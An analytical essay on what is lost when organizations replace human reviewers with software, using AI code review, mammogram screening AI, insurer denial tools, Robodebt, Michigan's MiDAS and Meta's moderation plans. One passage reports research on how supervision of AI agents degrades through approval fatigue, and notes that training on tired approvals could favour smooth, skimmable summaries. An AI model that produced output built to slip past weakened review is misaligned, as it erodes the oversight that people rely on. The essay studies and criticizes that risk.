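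Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written review comment by a person fell from 39 to 21 percent.

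These shares understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 in the earlier period there were 310 in the later one, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The company produced far more code and let machines check much of the increase. It didn't save money by cutting review, since people still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports interviews with developers suggesting that a growing number of pull requests may lead other teams to adopt AI review too.

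The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change that caused trouble, declined slightly. He and his colleagues also found that within one or two weeks of merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human review had been catching many serious errors, and neither the software nor the AI reviewers had made up for its loss, reverts should probably have increased. The results are therefore some evidence that much of the lost review accomplished little.

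A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 changes contain 20 defects. Reviewers catch 10, and developers later notice and revert 3 of the 10 that get through. If less thorough review catches only 6 defects, 14 get through. If developers then notice and revert only one in five of those, because fewer developers have read the code, there are still about 3 reverts. The revert rate stays about the same, but the number of undetected defects rises from 7 to about 11.

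Other figures from the company are ambiguous. He and colleagues estimate that, at the April 2026 level of AI use, each developer produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes may have repaired old defects that nobody had had time for, or new ones in AI-written code. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can also take years to cause trouble. He and colleagues conclude that their data are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out a slower one.

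### Why good results may not last

A system can perform worse in routine use than in a trial because the cases change. When the NHS researchers ran Google's AI on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, the data differed enough from the earlier mammograms that they had to recalibrate the threshold for flagging a scan. The AI's output had no effect on patients in that study, but a clinic that had already stopped using radiologists to read scans might have learned of the problem from unexpected numbers of recalls or from later cancers. A new scanner or a software update could cause a similar shift after a successful trial.

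Detecting rare errors requires very large samples. By a common rule of thumb, if nobody finds an error in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. The Spanish AI cleared 19,917 mammograms. Even if radiologists had found no cancer in any of them, the true rate of missed cancers could have been as high as 1.5 per 10,000, the same rate as in the low-scoring Norwegian mammograms. A trial of this size therefore can't reliably distinguish a system that misses nothing from one that would miss about 100 detectable cancers in a national program over several years. EDITH should provide better evidence, and if it compares two equal groups, the uncertainty about interval cancers should be less than half as wide as in MASAI.

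Reviewers also produce the data that reveal failures. We know that the Norwegian AI gave low scores to 107 cancers only because radiologists read those mammograms too. If nobody reads the low-scoring mammograms, the missed cancers are found between screenings or at the next one, and the hospital can't easily tell which ones a radiologist would have seen. The hospital could have people read a random sample, but the sample would have to be large because the errors are rare. At 1.5 missed cancers per 10,000 mammograms, it would have to check 20,000 to find three.

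The Spanish researchers recognize part of this problem. They say a program would need additional quality checks if a large share of its images never reached a radiologist, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. A radiologist who opens a mammogram can see that it is blurred or badly positioned, but AI built only to score cancer risk might give it a low score.

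Reviewers may also discourage vendors from selling weak systems. If customers compare every output with their own judgement, the vendor has a reason to fix problems before the sale. This effect is plausible, but the screening trials cannot measure it because radiologists were present in every group. The trials also cannot show whether the remaining readers will gradually lose skill or attention.

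These objections apply more to removing the only human reader than to removing one of two. While one radiologist still reads every mammogram, the program can compare the radiologist's judgements with the AI's and notice if they begin to diverge.

### What an organization would have to show

Before an organization removes reviewers, it should compare decisions made with and without them, either on the same cases or by assigning cases at random. It should use its own cases and the version of the software it will run. The comparison has to count the correct decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones as well as the errors they catch. It also needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the reviewers noticing it, such as the rate of interval cancers in screening (cancers diagnosed after a negative result and before the next scheduled screening), and it has to run long enough for that harm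 to appear.

The organization should decide beforehand how much additional harm it would accept, and then collect enough cases to rule out a larger increase. The count must include harm to people who will never complain or sue. Otherwise an indebted owner could pass the test only because the harm falls on others. If the organization argues that the reviewers' time or pay would do more good elsewhere, it should also show where that time or money will go. A hospital can make this argument if it moves radiologists to women awaiting a diagnosis. The argument doesn't apply to a company that spends the savings on loan interest, although removing review may still be justified there if the reviewers were adding nothing.

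Finally, the organization needs a way to find out if removing review was a mistake. It has to keep checking a sample large enough to detect the errors that matter, state the error rate at which review would resume, and keep access to people who can still do the work.

MASAI largely meets this standard for replacing most second readings in programs like Sweden's. The evidence is weaker for letting AI clear most mammograms alone, since the Spanish trial failed its test on recalls and no program has yet shown what happens to women whose mammograms nobody reads. The software company's results don't meet the standard, because the company didn't compare outcomes with and without human review and its main measure of error counts only problems that developers noticed.

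The evidence takes much less work to collect where errors are common. If independent assessors examined 400 of the invented insurer's proposed refusals, they would find about 40 mistakes, of which the clerk would have corrected about 28. At six minutes a file, the assessors would need 40 hours, or about one working week.

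## The view that review is kept on paper and loses its substance

An insurer that never runs such a test may not notice when its clerk stops catching errors. On this view, organizations usually let human review become a mere signature rather than abolish it openly, and the person who signed takes the blame when an error is discovered.

Green (2021) set out much of the argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, after examining 41 laws and policy documents. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Read literally, such a rule stops applying as soon as any person takes part, so an agency can avoid it by having an employee sign off on the machine's output. Seven try to prevent this by requiring "meaningful" human involvement, but none gives a standard for judging which kinds of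 review are meaningful.

Green also argues that these rules shift blame onto frontline staff. Detroit police once arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. In the earlier model, a quick sign-off was worth paying for only when a law penalized having no reviewer. If the reviewer also takes the blame for errors, the deployer has another reason to pay for a sign-off, even one that catches hardly any of them.

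Green writes about public agencies and bases the argument more on the limits of human attention than on budgets. The evidence that financial pressure can reduce review to a formality comes mainly from US health insurers.

### How an insurer forecasts a nursing-home stay

The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member, so the insurer keeps whatever it doesn't spend on care. It can save a lot on care after a hospital stay. A stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average in 2022, while 30 days of nursing visits at home cost about $1,907, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The insurer decides through prior authorization whether to pay for the nursing facility, and it can also stop paying partway through the stay.

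Several insurers hired naviHealth to manage these decisions. Its software, nH Predict, uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities to find similar people in a database of 6 million patients. From their records it estimates how long the patient will need care and sets a target discharge date. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT described the system in a 2023 investigation, which appears on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

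In one case, software estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th. According to her medical notes, she was in severe pain and could not dress or get to the bathroom without help. A doctor had taken part in the decision. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate in asserting that she no longer qualified for care. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

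A forecast of this kind can be accurate on average but wrong for nearly every patient. If half of a group of similar patients need 10 days and half need 23, the average of 16.5 days suits none of them. A reviewer is useful here because they can see whether a particular patient is the kind who needs 10 days or 23.

But naviHealth gave its staff a reason not to use that knowledge. It set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3 percent of the forecast days, and later within 1 percent, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). Suppose a manager has 20 patients with a forecast of 16.6 days each, or 332 days altogether. If the 1 percent applies to the whole group, the manager has about three spare days for all of them. A single patient who needs ten more days would break the target unless others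 left early. The reporters' summary, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, adds that employees who did not keep to the forecasts risked losing their jobs. When employees argued for more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm.

The companies reject this account. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a spokesperson for UnitedHealthcare, the largest of the insurers, said medical directors or other clinicians, "not technology tools", make every final decision to refuse care on medical grounds. A naviHealth spokesperson said the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". Some patients who contested a cut-off also lost, including Judith Sullivan, who still could not walk more than a few feet when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying. An administrative law judge ruled against her.

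Both accounts can be true. A physician may make every final decision and still follow the forecast nearly every time. The companies would have to say how often their physicians overruled the forecast to settle the matter, and their replies did not include that figure.

### UnitedHealthcare's denials from 2019 to 2022

UnitedHealth Group, which owns UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in May 2020. UnitedHealthcare announced internally in March 2021 that naviHealth would take over its care after hospital discharge, and 2022 was the first full year of the arrangement. The Senate subcommittee obtained the insurer's previously unpublished denial rates for those years.

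| Share of requests UnitedHealthcare initially denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| All three together | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

Denials rose from about 22,000 a year to about 74,000, partly because the number of requests grew. The insurer's denial rate for all kinds of care rose only slightly, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. Medicare's regulators collected only that overall rate, so they could not have seen the change.

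The timing fits the claim that naviHealth drove the increase, but not perfectly. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities had almost tripled by 2020, before naviHealth took over. Humana, another large insurer, had used naviHealth for some of this care since 2017, yet its denial rate for these facilities fell from 7.1 percent in 2019 to 6.3 percent in 2022. CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, denied 19.7 percent of such requests in 2022, considerably more than UnitedHealthcare. So naviHealth's involvement does not always raise denials, and UnitedHealthcare may have started from an unusually lenient position.

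Denial rates also don't show how many denials were wrong. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* reports UnitedHealthcare's objection that the subcommittee ignored Medicare criteria requiring closer scrutiny of post-acute care. The subcommittee's majority staff, who worked for a Democratic senator, wrote the report, and Humana called it partisan. The best independent figure comes from federal inspectors, who sampled requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019. They found that 13 percent met Medicare's rules and should have been approved. That sample covers many insurers and kinds of care, and it predates most of UnitedHealthcare's increase.

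### Reviewers' time in the insurers' own documents

In spring 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee considered two tools for its reviewers. One directs a nurse or doctor to the relevant evidence in a patient's file. In the company's tests, it cut the time for each request by six to ten minutes. According to the committee's minutes, it is never a valid reason to approve or deny a case. The other, called the Auto Authorization Model, approves some requests automatically and sets the rest aside for staff. In its tests, reviewers worked faster and denied more requests. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against coverage that the original reviewers had missed.

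That explanation may be right, and time spent searching a long file adds nothing to a decision. But the insurer would also have had to count the requests that reviewers wrongly refused to know whether review had improved. The committee discussed the cost of "increasing manual review rates" at its next meeting and tentatively approved the model, according to the Senate subcommittee.

In January 2019, CVS expected its Medicare Advantage division to receive 16 percent more requests for approval of surgery and other procedures that year, and planned for the team that reviewed them to shrink from 242 people to 220. Each reviewer would have had about 28 percent more requests, minus any that software could approve automatically.

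A CVS presentation from October 2022 suggests that the company saved far more by denying admissions than it could by cutting the cost of review. CVS estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 hospital and other inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. It put the savings from 225,000 denials of such admissions at $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. Some of those denials were presumably correct, and the figures cover all of CVS's insurance business. Even so, the earlier model omits a large saving by counting only the reviewer's pay, because an insurer that wrongly refuses a treatment also saves the price of the treatment. The insurer therefore has much more to gain from having its reviewers refuse more treatments than from dismissing them.

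CVS told Fierce Healthcare that many of the documents were outdated or drafts, and that it had recently received a perfect score in a government audit of its compliance with new rules.

Managers can also influence reviewers without software. In late 2021, Humana held two training sessions on long-term acute care hospitals, each with more than 100 reviewers. Humana stressed the high cost of these hospitals, and in both sample cases the correct answer was to deny the request. Its denial rate for these hospitals rose from 49.5 percent in 2021 to 61.4 percent in 2022, though much of the rise was a return to an earlier level. The rate had been 57.3 percent in 2019, before Humana relaxed its requirements during the pandemic.

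### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial

At the insurer Cigna, the time spent on review seems to have fallen almost to zero. When a doctor's office bills Cigna for certain tests, software compares the code for the test with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is on an approved list, Cigna pays. If not, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, called medical directors, for denial. Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

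According to internal documents that the news organizations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum examined in 2023, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At six minutes each, the claims would have taken 30,000 hours, the work of nearly 90 full-time doctors over the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that time. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 denials took ten seconds. The company sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

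The reviews were fast largely because full reviews were too expensive. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore simply paid many small claims. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a full review had cost $200, reviewing those claims properly would have cost about $3.6 million. Cigna could profit from the denials only if each review cost less than about $135, and it added the test to the list.

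Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The earlier model predicts quick sign-offs under such a law. Cigna, however, had been paying these claims without reviewing them, which favored patients, so there was no thorough review to weaken. The doctor's signature allowed it to start refusing the claims.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them, but it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The 1.2-second figure is therefore based on the documents and the accounts of former employees. Cigna (2023) said in a July 2023 press release that inaccurate media coverage had caused confusion about a simple process for paying doctors faster. It also called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" in court, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still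 shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

Cigna defends PxDx most fully on a page of "key facts" on its website. It says there that PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has had them, so nobody goes without care. According to Cigna, the software pays 94 percent of the claims automatically. It only matches codes, without AI, and medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match. Cigna adds that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for a denied test.

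These points mean each error is likely to do less harm, but most of them aren't about how long a doctor spends on a denial. The dispute is about the 6 percent of claims that Cigna says its medical directors review, not the 94 percent that no doctor needs to see.

The case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, is a counterexample to any claim by Cigna that a doctor adds little when the rule is this simple. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial, partly because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled both doctors seven months after the test. More time for the first doctor might have made no difference if Cigna's doctors were applying the same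 rule as the software. One case can't establish an error rate, and neither can appeals, since Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal.

### Why review decays without a plan to weaken it

A reviewer with enough time and no quota may still catch few errors. Automation bias can make people miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow the system's advice when the evidence contradicts it. Green cites a 2020 study by Fussey and Murray of police in London who used live facial recognition. The officers judged three times as many of the computer's matches to be correct as actually were, although nobody had told them to accept the matches. A live operation leaves little time to think, so automation bias may not be the only cause.

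People can also distrust a machine when they shouldn't. In several parts of the US, judges have frequently overruled software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and Green concludes that these overrides typically made decisions worse. A reviewer who often disagrees with the system is therefore not necessarily a good one.

Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" in people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as writing and testing code. An agent may ask its user for permission again and again while producing plans and records faster than anyone can read them, so users stop paying attention to what they approve. Some developers treat an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests.

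More accurate software can make this worse. The clerk at the invented insurer reads 100 proposed refusals a day, and about one in ten is wrong. If only one in 500 were wrong, the clerk would come across one error a week, and it is hard to read carefully all week to catch a single error.

Reviewers can also lose the skill to review. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators lose practice as machines take over more of the work, and so are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening with AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that developers may train future systems on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make later review harder.

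Their paper argues a position and reports no measurements of its own. The work it cites ranges from an observational study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies to developers' descriptions of their own boredom. This evidence reasonably supports the mechanisms but doesn't show how fast reviewers get worse at catching errors. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

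People can catch some of an algorithm's errors, so it goes too far to claim that they cannot oversee algorithms at all. In the Stockholm screening trial, adding a radiologist caught some cancers that the AI alone missed, but also led to more recalls. Green mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and leaves open to what extent better design could improve oversight.

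### Separating cost targets from human limits

Reviewers may miss errors because they have too little time or because they have stopped paying attention, and a low catch rate doesn't show which. An organization could find out by planting known errors and giving half its reviewers three times as long per case, with no speed target. Suppose reviewers normally catch 10 percent of the planted errors. If the group with more time catches 55 percent, the targets were the main problem. If it catches only 15 percent, more time alone won't help much, and the cause is probably attention, skill or the way the software presents its conclusions.

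If cost targets are to blame, the remedy is to change what the organization rewards. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and ensuring that reviewers don't benefit from approving an output. Training the reviewers would achieve little, because even a Cigna doctor who could recognize every wrongful denial would still miss them when spending 1.2 seconds on each case.

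Addressing reviewers' human limits requires changing the work itself. Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the machine's, which Green also considers promising. They can also take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly handle some cases without AI. Approval can be required only for decisions with serious consequences. Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning are less reliable, because in several experiments they increased people's trust in wrong answers. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

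The two causes reinforce each other because most of these remedies take up working time. If reviewers spend one day in ten handling cases without AI, the organization loses up to a tenth of its capacity to check the AI's output. An indebted owner is likely to cut that day first, since the resulting loss of skill won't appear in this year's accounts.

Green proposes that before a public agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it, provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and obtain public approval. This would address both causes of decay if the agency had to test reviewers at the speed they would work on the job. A test with unhurried volunteers would be weak evidence of how staff with a quota perform.

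### Signs of nominal review

An outsider can look for several signs that a review exists only on paper. Each also has a possible innocent explanation.

| Sign | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers spend seconds on each case | Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial | The rule is so simple that a person adds nothing |
| Reviewers almost never overrule the system | Physicians at naviHealth who deferred to the forecast | The system makes few errors |
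| Decisions closely follow the system's output | Payments that ended on or near the forecast date | The forecasts are accurate |
| Most appeals succeed | More than 80 percent of appeals to Medicare Advantage insurers | People appeal the clearest mistakes, or send new evidence |
| Work grows faster than staff | CVS's plan for 2019 | Software approves the easy cases |
| Staff face penalties for disagreeing with the system | The risk of dismissal at naviHealth | Staff were departing from it for bad reasons |

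Very short review times are the strongest evidence that reviewers are not reading the files, because nobody can open and read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Longer times are much weaker evidence that a file was read, since a clerk can leave it open for six minutes and read only the summary. Review time should also vary with the difficulty of the case, so identical times for simple and complicated files are a warning sign even when the average seems long enough.

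The share of denials overturned on appeal is a poor estimate of how many denials were mistaken, because patients appeal only some of them. In 2022, patients appealed fewer than 10 percent of Medicare Advantage denials, and insurers reversed more than 80 percent of the denials they reconsidered. Out of 1,000 denials, that might mean 100 appeals and 80 reversals. The share of all denials that were mistaken is probably below 80 percent, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but above 8 percent, since many people with good cases never do. A random sample of denials, like the one the federal inspectors took, gives a better estimate because it doesn't depend on who appeals.

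UnitedHealthcare noticed that its rate of successful appeals after hospital discharge was high. In late 2022 and early 2023, employees discussed using machine learning to flag cases similar to ones that patients had appealed. One stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. But the Senate subcommittee points out that this would direct attention to patients who were likely to appeal, rather than to everyone the insurer had wrongly refused. An insurer that did this would improve its appeal figures without helping patients who never appeal.

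Penalties show what an employer wanted from its reviewers, and an inspector can find them in scorecards, bonus schemes and dismissal records. An employer that wanted accurate decisions would penalize reviewers for wrongly agreeing with the system as well as for wrongly disagreeing. According to STAT's reporters, naviHealth's target counted any departure from the forecast against the case manager, even when the patient needed the extra days.

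## Whether the healthcare pattern appears when AI replaces reviewers

Cigna's doctors still signed every denial, though they spent about a second on each. Other organizations have removed people from a whole class of decisions, or are doing so now. Their experience is the closest thing to a test of whether the findings from hospitals and nursing homes apply to automated decisions. In those studies, owners under financial pressure cut staff, and the resulting harm was spread too thinly for any one facility to notice.

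### Where the comparison with hospitals holds and where it fails

Reviewers, like nurses, are a regular expense whose main benefit is preventing harm. The harm from cutting them can also take years to come to light. Someone wrongly accused of fraud because of a computer error may need a long time to clear their name. Similarly, heart-attack deaths took about three years to diverge after Medicare cut its payments to hospitals.

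Cutting reviewers removes a check but leaves the service in place, so the loss depends on how often the software is wrong and how often reviewers caught its errors. If both are low, as with the mammograms that AI rated low-risk, people may lose very little.

Software also improves from year to year, so an error rate from 2015 is a poor guide to current AI. A staffing study from 2015 is still a reasonable guide to hospitals in 2026, because a nurse can't look after many more patients now than then. The two best-documented cases of automation without reviewers, Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan, matched databases and applied fixed rules. They are good evidence of how organizations behave once they have removed reviewers, but they reveal hardly anything about how often a modern AI system errs.

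A program also repeats its mistakes. Suppose 50 clerks handle 1,000 cases each, and each clerk gets 20 wrong for reasons of their own. A program with a fault that affects 2 percent of the same 50,000 cases also makes 1,000 errors. But if the fault affects 40 percent, the program makes 20,000 errors, and it is hard to imagine 50 clerks all going wrong in the same way at once.

One advantage of a repeated fault is that once somebody identifies it, a search of the records can find everyone it affected. By contrast, Kannan and colleagues could estimate how many more patients died in emergency departments after a purchase, but nobody can tell which patients those were.

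### Robodebt and the savings target

Australian law bases welfare benefits on what a person earns each fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services compared the incomes people reported with their tax records. Where the two differed most, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Officers did about 20,000 of these reviews a year, according to the overview by the later royal commission into Robodebt, reproduced in the blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

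In its May 2015 budget, the government adopted a package of welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from pursuing 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. At the old pace, officers would have needed 43 years to review them. The department planned instead to have recipients explain each discrepancy on a website. If they didn't, a computer would calculate the debt by spreading their income evenly over the period their employer had given, which was often the whole year.

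In a hypothetical case, a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half. She reported all of this correctly, and her employer told the tax office that she had earned A$26,000 that year. The computer would divide this by 26, assign A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work, and issue a demand that she repay part of her benefits.

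Removing staff was part of the plan from the start. The commission found that running the whole process online in most cases was "critical to achieving the predicted savings". The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to use the website. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* adds that automation left recipients to disprove the debt and made it harder for them to reach a case officer. The commission could establish directly that financial pressure led to the removal of staff, whereas researchers in the healthcare studies had to infer this link from accounts and payroll. In Robodebt, however, the pressure came from a budget target rather than a loan.

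Keeping a person in the process would not have been enough to prevent the errors. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when someone didn't reply. Officers had earlier protected people by seeking better evidence before raising a debt, and Robodebt dropped that practice along with the officers.

Automation also multiplied the number of decisions. From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 letters a week, as many as its officers had reviewed in a year. The earlier reviews had concentrated on the largest and most suspicious discrepancies, so the commission thought those reviews had probably already found most of the money. The computer was therefore processing cases less likely to involve a real debt, and more of the department's accusations would have been wrong even if the method had been sound. A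 nursing home that cuts its staff cannot similarly reach forty times as many patients.

### Why Robodebt lasted until 2019

The errors were not hard to detect. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned that averaging might be unlawful. Pilots in 2015 showed that only about 40 percent of people made contact, so most were likely to be given a debt based on an average. By December 2016, Australian newspapers were reporting many plainly wrong debts, and the national council of welfare charities had written to the minister to explain the cause. The government continued the scheme for almost three more years.

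Several checks failed in that time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints about government agencies, reported in April 2017 that the system followed the law, and ministers then cited the report against their critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, while officials were preparing the proposal for cabinet. The Commission found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people.

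Recipients could also go to a tribunal, and some of its members ruled that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The Department of Human Services corrected those individual debts but kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few people learned of them. The minister ended the practice in November 2019, only after two recipients had taken their cases to the Federal Court and the government's Solicitor-General had advised that averages alone could not support a debt.

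In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the final compensation, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded this money and cancelled the remaining debts. A first settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million, and the 2026 settlement adds A$475 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments to people who chose an individual assessment should begin in mid-2028, more than eleven years after the errors became public.

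Robodebt cost more than it saved. In the Department of Social Services transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reads out the commission's figures of A$971 million in costs and A$406 million in savings. Compensation agreed since then brings the net loss to more than A$1 billion. But the 2015 budget counted savings over five years, and the largest compensation payment came after eleven years, under a different government.

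People returned to the process, at first to deal with enquiries rather than to check debts. The website worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that staff speak to a person before removing a marker that identifies them as vulnerable, and that the marker never expire automatically.

### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

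In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a $47 million computer system, MiDAS, to accuse people of fraud. For almost two years, MiDAS made these accusations without active human oversight, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Because of a fault in importing data, the system often lacked information it needed to decide whether someone had committed fraud.

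Most accounts quote the error rate from the first batch of cases the state re-examined. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the system had flagged 53,633 cases, and the state checked 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93 percent, were not fraud. Later batches had lower error rates. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed 47.5 percent of the cases it had reviewed so far that year. By August 2017 it had reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 cases, or 70 percent, and was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

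Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives a reversal rate of 85 percent for the same review of 62,784 cases. In the agency's own breakdown, that rate applies only to the 40,195 cases the computer alone had decided. The agency reversed 44 percent of the other 22,589, in which a person had played some part. In total, it reversed about 44,000 cases.

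This is the closest any of these examples comes to comparing decisions made with and without a person. If the two groups were otherwise alike, human involvement roughly halved the share of wrong accusations. They may well not have been alike, since nobody assigned the cases at random and staff may have handled the clearer ones. Even with people involved, 44 percent of the accusations were wrong, so the process was hardly genuine review.

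WKAR also reports that the people in these cases had not appealed. An agency that judged its software's accuracy by whether people appealed would have counted all 44,000 wrong accusations as correct.

The evidence of cost pressure is weaker than for Robodebt. Press accounts describe staff cuts at the agency around the time it introduced the system, but the agency's announcements about the review don't establish that the cuts caused the errors. Bridge Michigan describes a different motive. Two years before MiDAS began, the state had tightened its rules on who could claim, and the share of jobless residents who qualified fell from 40 percent to 27 percent by 2019. Steve Gray, who ran the agency by then and had earlier exposed the false accusations as an advocate for claimants, said the low figure was "baked into the system". The new rules would have reduced the share whatever software the agency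 used.

Michigan stopped the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a settlement in federal court that made the change binding. In 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to people it had wrongly accused. It also awarded a $78 million contract to replace the old system, which Bridge Michigan says was "designed to operate without human oversight".

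### Meta's plan for content moderation

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is using current AI to replace moderators, who decide whether posts and advertisements break its rules. Some moderators check what software has flagged and others make the first decision, so Meta's plan removes both reviewers and decision-makers.

In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems "over the next few years" and rely less on the outside firms that employ many of its moderators. It said it would switch only after the systems consistently outperformed its existing methods. Meta reported that in early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. They could also work in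 the languages of 98 percent of people online, while the previous methods covered about 80 languages. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those about appeals against losing an account and reports to the police.

The plan soon seemed to speed up. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a June *Financial Times* report that AI was doing half of this review work and that Meta wanted to reach 90 percent by the end of 2026. According to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), the target was for certain kinds of content. Even so, setting a target date is different from waiting until the systems are proven.

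Meta's cost pressure comes largely from its own spending on AI, not from a shortage of money like that of an indebted nursing home. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that the company spends billions a year on AI and cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, in spring 2026. According to a Reuters investigation summarized by Klaric (2026) in *The Pulse*, Meta's leaders at one point decided to shrink teams by 60 percent, but chief executive Mark Zuckerberg then changed his mind.

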